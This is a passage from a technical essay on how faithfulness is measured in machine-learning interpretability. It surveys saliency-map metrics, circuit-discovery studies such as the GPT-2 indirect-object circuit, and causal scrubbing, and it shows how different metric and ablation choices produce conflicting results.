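A second reply, from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, concerned what the weight test rewards. One of its measures of similarity, the structural similarity index, compares two maps patch by patch. Its key term is

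(2 × cov(A, B) + c) ÷ (var(A) + var(B) + c),

where A and B are the maps before and after randomisation, cov is their covariance, var is the variance of each and c is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole term is close to zero. In this test low similarity counts as success, so a method that printed random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks do resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

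Binder and colleagues also found that randomising layers can leave some of a network's computation intact. The test starts at the output, so the early layers stay unchanged for most of it, and anything they don't respond to, such as the smooth surface of a lake, remains irrelevant to the output. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. In one such network, ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. The network was still computing something similar, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too, and the test would have penalised it for that. This objection is weaker when every layer is random, as in the X-ray example.

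They then compared the methods by replacing the 30 regions that each map rated highest, one after another, with blurred copies and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation, which had done badly under randomisation, clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of the same researchers had helped to invent. They don't dispute that an explanation should depend on a network's weights, but they advise using randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all, and never to rank methods by how much their maps change.

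### Scores based on deletion

The blurring test belongs to the most common family of faithfulness metrics. They all rest on the idea that if a map is right, deleting the pixels it rates highly should lower the classifier's score. They differ in what researchers delete and record.

- AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. Researchers delete pixels one by one in the order given by the map, and note how far the score has dropped after each step. For L steps, AOPC = (sum of the L drops) ÷ (L + 1), averaged over many images. If a score of 0.9 goes to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.2, the drops are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the AOPC is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. When researchers delete the most relevant pixels first, a higher value is better. When they delete the least relevant first, a lower value is better, because the score should hold up.
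- Correlation scores. For a metric simply called "faithfulness", researchers delete one pixel at a time, restoring it before they go on to the next, and correlate each pixel's importance on the map with the drop it causes. A later version, faithfulness correlation, uses random groups of pixels and compares each drop with the total importance of the group.
- ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the most relevant pixels from every training image, train a new network on the damaged images and see how much accuracy it has lost.
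- Sufficiency and comprehensiveness. These come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text classifiers. The full versions average the formulas given earlier over lists of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Although all of these go by the name of faithfulness or something like it, they ask different questions. ROAR is the clearest case. Suppose a photograph of a wolf contains two clues, the snow and the ears, and the original network uses only the snow. A faithful map highlights the snow. But a new network trained without the snow can learn to use the ears, so its accuracy may hardly fall, and the faithful map will get a poor score. ROAR also evaluates only a method as a whole, never a single map. (The faithfulness score that Arora and colleagues used for circuits is different again.)

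An image can't have a hole in it, so "deleting" a pixel means giving it another colour. Researchers have used average colours, random colours and blurred copies of the image, often without explaining their choice.

### One network, opposite rankings

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* showed how much such choices can matter. The researchers trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They made maps of all 10,000 test images with four methods: plain gradients; gradient × input; SHAP, which divides the score among the pixels by a rule from game theory; and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. They added an edge detector as a baseline.

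Gradient × input did best when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and replaced with the average colour, but SHAP did best when they were replaced with random colours. Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last.

An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network, so it can't be a faithful explanation of the network, and a metric that ranks it first fails a basic test of validity. The researchers explained the result by noting that large areas of plain colour contain little that helps the network recognise an object. An edge detector rates those areas as unimportant, so deleting them first does little damage. But painting an edge in the average colour changes its contrast without removing it, which partly explains why edge-like maps did badly when the most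 relevant pixels were deleted first.

SHAP and gradient × input give some pixels negative values, marking them as evidence against the chosen class. The least-relevant-first test deleted these pixels first, and both methods did worse than deleting pixels at random, apparently because the network's confidence was already above 99% on 59% of the images, which left the score almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat random deletion.

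The study also measured whether each metric ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next. It used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it might as well be random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, for AOPC with the most relevant pixels first, and even that owed something to the edge detector, which that metric consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector it was 0.37. The lowest value was 0.04, for the single-pixel faithfulness score.

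The averages are still useful to an engineer who wants a method for general use, since 10,000 images let the researchers estimate each method's average AOPC very precisely. But they aren't enough to determine whether to trust one particular map.

Different metrics also correlated weakly with each other. For a given method, the correlation across images between the faithfulness score and AOPC with the most relevant pixels deleted first was between 0.00 and 0.34. Even two versions of AOPC that differed only in the replacement colour had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.77. These results come from one network and one set of small images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* presents them as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable and leaves open how often they are.

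### Three best explanations of one output

Better experiments may not make these disagreements go away. Shanklin and colleagues used an example with no noise, no sampling and no awkward replacement colours to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict.

A classifier has four inputs, A, B, C and D, and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. (Dividing by 20 turns the score into a probability.) Deleting A alone lowers the score by 12, B alone by 3, C alone by 2 and D alone by 1. But the inputs work in combination. With only A and B present the score is 1, with only C and D it is 6, and with only B and C it is 7. Here are three maps that explain the same output:

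| | Importance given to A, B, C, D | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Map 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Map 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity here is the average squared difference between the importance a map gives each input and the drop from deleting that input. Map 1 matches every drop, so its infidelity is 0. Map 2 is off by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 25.5.

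The sufficiency test keeps only each map's top two inputs. Map 2 scores best because its top two, B and C, retain 7 of the 20 points, a loss of 13, while Map 1's top two retain only 1. The comprehensiveness test deletes the top two inputs instead. Map 3 scores best because deleting C and D leaves A and B, which score only 1, a loss of 19.

Each map is the best by one criterion. More data would not help, because every number is already exact.

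The example is artificial, but Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found a similar conflict in a classifier trained on film reviews. Four methods scored the words in the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, ranked last on sufficiency but first on another metric, the share of words one must delete before the classifier's prediction flips. A method that deletes each word in turn ranked first on sufficiency and last on the other metric.

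Chan and colleagues then tried to work out which metrics to trust. They paired explanations from real methods with explanations made of random numbers, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset, and counted how often each metric gave the real explanation the better score. Averaged over three datasets, comprehensiveness did so 77% of the time for one classifier and 76% for the other. The figures were 74% and 75% for sufficiency, and 68% and 64% for the share-of-words metric. A cruder metric, which checks only whether deleting the most important word changes the classifier's prediction, gave the real explanation the better score about 10% of the time or less. It usually gives both explanations the same score because deleting one word seldom changes the prediction.

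Chan and colleagues recommend sufficiency and comprehensiveness on these grounds. The recommendation is reasonable, but telling a real explanation from random numbers is a minimal requirement, and both metrics failed it in about a quarter of cases. The two metrics also ranked different methods first in the four-input example, so adopting both would not settle which of two methods is better.

### Larger comparisons

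The disagreement persisted in bigger studies. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool for testing the metrics themselves. In their opening example, a network recognises digits pasted onto photographs, and plain gradients came first or last among three methods depending on the faithfulness metric.

MetaQuantus tests whether a metric is reliable, not whether it is valid. The metric's scores should hardly change when researchers add faint noise to an image or to the network's weights, but should change a lot when the noise is strong enough to change the network's answer. The tool combines the results into one number, where 1 is ideal. On ImageNet, pixel flipping, a deletion score similar to AOPC, had the best average of ten metrics, at 0.70. Faithfulness correlation had the worst, at 0.48.

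In one part of the test, Hedström and colleagues added faint noise and checked how often each of three saliency methods kept its place in the ranking. Methods kept their places about 71% of the time with pixel flipping and about 34% of the time with faithfulness correlation, compared with 33% if the three were shuffled at random. Faithfulness correlation relies on random groups of pixels, which may explain some of its instability.

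Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 saliency methods on 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. They computed 378,000 scores across nine datasets of two-dimensional images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. On the two-dimensional images, occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records the effect, ranked second by faithfulness correlation but sixteenth by pixel flipping. One method based on a network's attention weights ranked sixteenth by faithfulness correlation and first by pixel flipping.

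For three methods, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings in a large majority of cases, but for four others they did so only about 27% of the time.

Agreement between metrics was not always reassuring either. Three complexity metrics, meant to favor concise and understandable maps, agreed almost perfectly, but they rated GradCAM and its relatives, whose highlights form compact regions, as more complex than maps made of scattered dots. Klein and colleagues think the metrics are probably wrong here. All three treat each pixel separately, so they give better scores to maps that use few pixels, even if those pixels are widely scattered.

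More encouragingly, rankings mostly carried over from one dataset or network design to another when the type of data stayed the same. This suggests that researchers could have made steadier comparisons years earlier by agreeing on a few metrics, even imperfect ones, and sticking to them. Instead, each of the 18 earlier image studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had tested its own small selection of methods, usually with one or two metrics per property. Their results conflicted on GradCAM, among other methods. None had tested expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness in the new comparison.

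The study that introduced ROAR found that SmoothGrad and a similar technique could improve existing maps, but when Klein and colleagues tried this, they saw no substantial gain in faithfulness. The two studies used different metrics, so it is hard to know whether the improvement was real.

As a remedy, they rank the methods on every metric, then report the average rank and how widely the ranks vary. This limits the influence of any one eccentric metric. But the average still depends on which metrics go into it, and several of the 11 for faithfulness are variations on deleting pixels, so that idea gets more weight than the others.

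### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study that judged some of these metrics too unreliable for real use. They argue that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a saliency map doesn't come with a specific claim. A list of ten words might mean that the model's verdict depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. The numbers on a map might predict how far the score will drop when pixels are removed, or they might only rank the pixels.

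Anyone who scores faithfulness must decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in these terms and argue that the metrics disagree mostly because of these decisions and less because of measurement error.

This fits the four-input example very well but the reliability results less well. If faint noise can reorder a metric's ranking, the metric has a fault that deciding what faithfulness means won't fix. Shanklin and colleagues also leave open whether the choice of replacement colour is part of what a metric means or just a matter of technique.

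If their view is right, no single metric is correct, and researchers have to justify the one they choose by how the explanation will be used. Two papers would then be comparable only if both research teams had the same use in mind and made the same decisions. This is a more modest goal than a universal scale, but researchers could reach it for a given application.

Their test case is lending. American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP. The method takes the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and divides it among factors such as credit history and missed payments. Because the notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short, someone just above the approval line is a better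 reference than someone with an excellent record.

The purpose of the notice does not fully determine which reasons it should list. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score when they occur together, but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons will name the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either named reason. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The lender could instead rank each factor by the effect of correcting it alone, but when two faults are both present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so this rule gives neither any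 weight.

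## Circuit case studies: a different test in each paper

A saliency map for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" might highlight the two names. In a circuit study, researchers try to go further and show which parts of the model read the names, what those parts pass on, and how the model arrives at "Mary". They can test their account by interfering with those parts, so the best-known circuit papers did report numbers. But each paper used a different method of interfering, which made the numbers hard to compare.

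### How researchers find a circuit

The circuits in these studies consist mostly of attention heads and MLPs. An attention head copies information from one token's position to another. An MLP is a block of neurons that processes the information at a single position. Many of the studies use GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

The usual way to find the important parts is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

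1. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the prompt is again "The Colosseum is in", but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the model answers "Paris" in the patched run but not in the corrupted one, the patched component probably carries information about which landmark the prompt named. Repeating the patched run for every component produces a ranking.

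Researchers often measure partial effects with the logit difference. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If it is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the patch has restored (0 − (−3)) ÷ (3 − (−3)) = 0.5 of the gap.

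A list of important components counts as a circuit only if those components are enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers test this by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Twenty-six heads and one name

The most studied example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", the person receiving the drink. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

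To find the circuit, they refined activation patching into path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to certain later components and leaves its other effects alone. They started from the output and worked backwards. The result was a circuit of 26 heads, whose main part works in three steps:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads (S is for subject) use that signal to turn later heads away from "John".
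- Name mover heads pick up the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Some of the other heads help detect the repetition. Two negative name movers push against the right answer, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. Eight backup name movers do little until the regular ones are disabled. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

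For the final check, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Averaging removes the information about which name is correct but keeps what the sentences share, including that a name should come next. They then applied three criteria. Below, F is the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and K a set of heads within the circuit.

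- Faithfulness: the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: the circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task. If researchers remove the same heads K from both, the circuit and the model should still perform alike, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain nothing superfluous. For every head v there should be some K such that removing v as well as K makes a clear difference to F(C without K).

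On the faithfulness test, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness was harder to establish. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and a researcher finds only one, that route alone may be perfectly faithful. But when the researcher removes it from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model can still use the other route. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. A search for the worst case, which added heads to the removed set K one at a time, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of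 the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit for comparison, leaving out the backup and negative heads and a few minor ones. It had about half the heads but was at least as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to include the rest. On completeness, the simpler circuit did clearly worse for random subsets and whole classes, but the two did about equally badly in the worst-case search. Few circuit papers of the period probably gave readers as much material for criticism, and readers can judge how good the 87% is only because the paper included a baseline.

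The 87% also depends on parts of the model that the circuit doesn't explain, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing them all left the model unable to do the task. The researchers also couldn't explain how the S-inhibition heads find the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues ran one experiment that needed no faithfulness score. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. This is good evidence that their account captures something real about the model, though they acknowledge that somebody could have found this way of causing errors without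 it.

Even the model's success rate on this task varies between papers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80%, apparently because it requires the right name to be more probable than every other token, not just the other name.

### Three similar percentages

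Two papers from 2023 reported headline figures close to 87%. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Their metric was the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. To ablate a connection, they fed it activations from the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year, for which nearly every ending is valid.

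*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a far larger model from Google DeepMind, picks the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice test. The researchers calculated how much each head and MLP added directly to the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average for A, B, C and D.

| Study | Model | Task | Metric | Ablation | Headline result |
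|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters | Name the indirect object | Logit difference between two names | Heads outside the circuit set to their average over sentences with three unrelated names | The circuit reaches 87% of the model's score |
| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters | Continue a span of years | Probability of valid years minus probability of invalid years | Connections outside the circuit fed activations from a sentence with a year ending in 01 | The circuit scores 72.7% and the model 81.7%, a ratio of about 89% |
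| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Choose the letter of the right answer | Direct contribution to the correct letter's logit | None for the headline figure; activations swapped between prompts in later checks | 45 of 5,200 heads and MLPs supply 80% of the positive contributions |

The 80% can't be compared directly with the 87% and 89%, because it is a share of a sum of separate contributions, not of performance. The sum excludes components that push against the right answer, whereas Wang and colleagues included two such heads in their circuit. Direct contributions can also mislead. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the components one by one, the two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation.

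The other two studies used the same model but tested their circuits differently. The indirect-object test left all the MLPs intact, whether or not anyone understood what they did. In the greater-than circuit, the MLPs do the main computation, and Hanna and colleagues cut off any input to them that the circuit didn't include.

The ratio of 89% also treats zero as the bottom of the scale, and it isn't. When Hanna and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, disabling the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, the score fell to −36.6%, because the model now put most of its probability on invalid years. If −36.6% were the floor, the circuit would have recovered (72.7 + 36.6) ÷ (81.7 + 36.6), or 92%, of the distance to the full model. (That is only a rough guide to the floor, since disabling the circuit is not the same as disabling everything.)

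### An invented circuit that scores 0.86 and 0.30

Later papers often dealt with the floor explicitly, by subtracting the score of the fully ablated model, as Arora and colleagues did for their circuits of neurons:

faithfulness = (F(circuit) − F(all ablated)) ÷ (F(model) − F(all ablated)).

Scores on this scale from 0 to 1 are not directly comparable across types of ablation, because three of the formula's four terms, all except F(model), depend on the type used (F(all ablated) appears twice).

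In an invented example, two researchers test the same circuit in a model whose full logit difference is 4.0. The first ablates components by inserting average values. The circuit then scores 3.5 and the fully ablated model 0.5, so faithfulness is (3.5 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.0 ÷ 3.5 = 0.86. The second ablates the same components by inserting zeros. The circuit now scores 1.2 and the fully ablated model 0, so faithfulness is 1.2 ÷ 4.0 = 0.30. The same circuit would look nearly complete in the first researcher's paper and mostly missing in the second's.

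Both researchers are correct, because they are testing different things. Components outside a circuit often supply something constant, such as a signal that the next word should be a name, and components inside it may depend on that signal. Replacing the outside components' outputs with their average values preserves the signal, while replacing them with zeros removes it. The first researcher therefore tested whether the circuit can pick the right name once the rest of the model has established that a name is due, and the second tested whether it can do the whole task alone. Wang and colleagues chose averages partly for this reason, and found zero ablation noisy in practice.

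In practice, scores can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which used a normalised measure of this kind, reports 0.07 for one circuit and 3.48 for another. The second circuit favoured the measured answer far more strongly than the model did, so its high score doesn't indicate a better match. As the researchers added features to their circuits, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and sometimes moved away from it, so readers can't tell from a low score how much of a circuit is missing.

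### Choices made during the search

Similar choices affect which components end up in a circuit before anyone scores it. Zhang and Nanda tested this by repeating earlier searches with different settings.

Zhang and Nanda first compared ways of corrupting the prompt. Some researchers swap a key word for a similar one, as in the Colosseum example. Others add random noise to the numbers that represent the word inside the model. An influential 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues had used noise to trace factual recall to MLPs in the early-middle layers of a larger GPT-2 model. Zhang and Nanda ran both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The peak in those layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps, and with swaps it hardly stood out.

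Word swaps and noise also gave different results for the indirect-object heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, each method detected six of the 13 heads they were looking for, but not the same six. Word swaps detected one of the three name movers and noise detected none, while noise detected a duplicate token head that swaps missed. Noise also gave a negative score to a head that, according to Wang and colleagues, helps with the task.

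Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. On normal sentences, the name movers directed 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they directed 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one, which suggests that the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. They describe this evidence as tentative, and word swaps produced the sharper peaks in some arithmetic tasks.

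The choice of metric could reverse a conclusion about which tokens mattered more. In the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching the last token of the subject with that of patching its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, patching the last token had 1.74 times the effect of patching the middle ones as measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as measured by logit difference. When they swapped words instead, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token had the larger effect on both metrics.

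Measuring effects by probability can hide components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted prompt has already reduced that answer's probability to 0.03, such a component can lower it by 0.03 at most, and will look harmless. Logits have no such floor, so Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, along with word swaps wherever possible. They also recommend trying different words to corrupt. Corrupting the second mention of "John" missed most of the name movers, whereas corrupting the two names in the first clause found all three with almost every technique.

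These recommendations are sensible, and results would have been more comparable if the field had adopted them in 2020. But they don't make the earlier results comparable, and the last one, to try several corruptions, implies that no single run gives the full list.

### One circuit, scored many ways

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how circuits are scored rather than how they are found. They identified six choices that define an ablation test: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths; what to insert in place of what is ablated; which token positions to ablate; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

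To see how much this mattered, they took the indirect-object circuit as Wang and colleagues had published it and changed the test.

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
- Inserting activations from a single sentence with unrelated names, instead of an average over many, tended to lower it. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
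- Ablating at every token position, and not only at those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered it.

Some scores were above 100% and others were below 0%. The version that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in their circuit if they had seen these scores instead of 87%, and might have included different connections.

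Even the order of averaging affected the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then calculated the percentage. Miller and colleagues got much higher figures when they calculated a percentage for each sentence and averaged those. In a hypothetical case with two sentences, the model's logit differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives 100%. The second gives 137.5%, the average of 75% and 200%.

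Calculating a percentage for each sentence also shows how unevenly the circuit performs. On a few sentences it scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Even without those sentences, the scores varied widely. An average of 87% can therefore combine sentences where the circuit overshoots with others where it fails. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should report the worst case as well as the average.

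They found similar problems with two other published circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions, and its score depended heavily on the type of ablation. The other recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With everything replaced by averages, the model was right about a third of the time, as one would expect from guessing among three sports. With activations from another athlete, it was right 0% of the time, because the researchers always chose an athlete from a different sport and so gave the model a wrong answer to repeat. "Everything ablated" can thus mean a model that knows nothing or a model that has been misled. (The original researchers were looking for the place where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to find the full circuit.)

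Even a model with a known circuit doesn't settle which test is right. Miller and colleagues examined models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a tiny transformer. One such program computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. In the compiled model, one connection carries only each token's position to a later component, and the positions are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't.

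This ambiguity had already affected a comparison of methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching experiments, and judged it and two alternatives partly by whether they recovered known circuits. For the Tracr models, the answer key listed the connections that matter under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched by swapping in activations from other inputs, and none of the three fully matched the key. When Miller and colleagues made a key based on swaps and adapted the two alternatives to work on connections, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

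For published circuits in ordinary language models, automated methods were scored against what earlier researchers had found by hand, so any peculiarity in those researchers' ablation affected the scores.

Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation to suit the circuit. A circuit defined by connections should be tested by ablating connections, and one defined by token positions should be tested at those positions. The choice also depends on what the circuit is supposed to do. They advise replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include deciding to output a name, and with averages if it should only choose between names.

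Circuits from different papers can be put through the same tests. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied one set of statistical tests to six published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model, a weakness that would have been hard to spot from the original papers.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was an earlier attempt at a general test. It criticised interpretability papers for evaluating their explanations with ad hoc methods and offered a single procedure for evaluating nearly all such explanations. Some of the people who worked on the indirect-object circuit were also involved in this project.

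A faithfulness score tests only whether a set of components is sufficient. Causal scrubbing also tests what the researcher says each component does. Any explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If a component detects only whether a number is even, then exchanging its activation on 4 for its activation on 10 shouldn't affect the model's output.

Redwood's own example is a small network that receives three numbers. The explanation to be tested is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, component D checks whether either condition holds, and component C is irrelevant. The procedure is:

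1. Choose an input, say 5, 6, 7.
2. Replace A's activation with the one it has on another input whose first number is above 3, say 8, 0, 4. Treat B and D in the same way, each with its own matching input.
3. Replace C's activation with the one it has on any input at all.
4. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds into each component, back to the start of the network, so that all the exchanges the explanation permits happen together.
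5. Repeat for many inputs and measure the average loss, which is the prediction error that training tries to reduce.

The score in Redwood's main examples is

(loss with shuffled answers − loss after scrubbing) ÷ (loss with shuffled answers − loss of the intact model).

An explanation scores 100% if scrubbing does not worsen the model's average performance, and 0% if the scrubbed model performs no better than the intact model does when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs.

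Redwood tried this on a small model that judges whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. The team had three claims about the model, one about which heads pass important information to the output and two about how those heads get it. The first claim scored 88% when combined with one of the others and 84% with the other, and all three together scored 72%.

In a two-layer language model, the team tested the standard account of the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. On text where induction should be useful, this account recovered only 35% of the model's performance. After the team added several more routes to the account, including one that matches three consecutive tokens instead of one, it recovered 86%. The team could therefore measure progress within the study, which almost nobody else in circuit research could do at the time.

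Comparing scores between studies is harder. The bracket model's scores fell as the explanation became more detailed, because a more detailed explanation permits more exchanges and so has more ways to fail. An explanation that permits no exchanges would score 100% but be uninformative. A vague explanation that scores 88% may therefore reflect less understanding than a precise one that scores 72%, and the procedure includes no rule for weighing detail against accuracy.

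Causal scrubbing can also pass wrong explanations. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. If an explanation omits components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, scrubbing may disable them and make the explanation look better than it is. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, ran the test on artificial networks whose workings they knew. It confirmed the correct explanations and could measure how wrong an incorrect one was, but it also passed some false ones. They attributed the false passes mainly to cancellation. Suppose a model has losses of 1 and 3 on two inputs, and scrubbing under a false explanation changes them to 3 and 1. The average is still 2, so the explanation scores 100% even though it is wrong about both inputs.

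Redwood expected to use causal scrubbing for much of its later interpretability work, but gave up interpretability within months. In a later review posted under the original article, co-author Buck Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, though he called the team's results with it on the indirect-object task "mediocre". He guessed at three reasons why few others had taken up causal scrubbing: it is fairly annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers weren't much concerned with checking whether their explanations were faithful.

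By then, Shlegeris had concluded that faithful explanations of realistic models are infeasible, so he had reason to blame low scores on the explanations rather than the test. Another commenter replied with a list of several uses of causal scrubbing on small models, and had found that a published explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic held up quite well. Some explanations can therefore do well on the test, but the ones that did were of models far smaller than those people wanted to understand.

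The computation required was another obstacle. The full procedure treats every path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. They left such tests out of their own study.

In another comment, one of the team also regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the scores, when in fact they were "pretty confused about this". A metric can become standard even if it takes a lot of resources to compute or is imperfect, as ImageNet accuracy was, but it is hard to persuade a field to adopt one whose inventors aren't sure what it measures.

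*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out an alternative to causal scrubbing, a general theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. The theory builds on work that began before causal scrubbing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey of the field, still found that most studies used ad hoc evaluations, which made progress difficult to measure.

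Without a common test, contradictions between papers could go unresolved. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that reached opposite conclusions about how the same kind of network produces the same behaviour. A third paper was needed to establish that both were partly right and that their experiments had been too different to compare. By then circuit research had its first shared leaderboards, in the MIB benchmark, but Lan and colleagues found that the field still had no agreed way to check an individual claim.

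## The absence of ground truth

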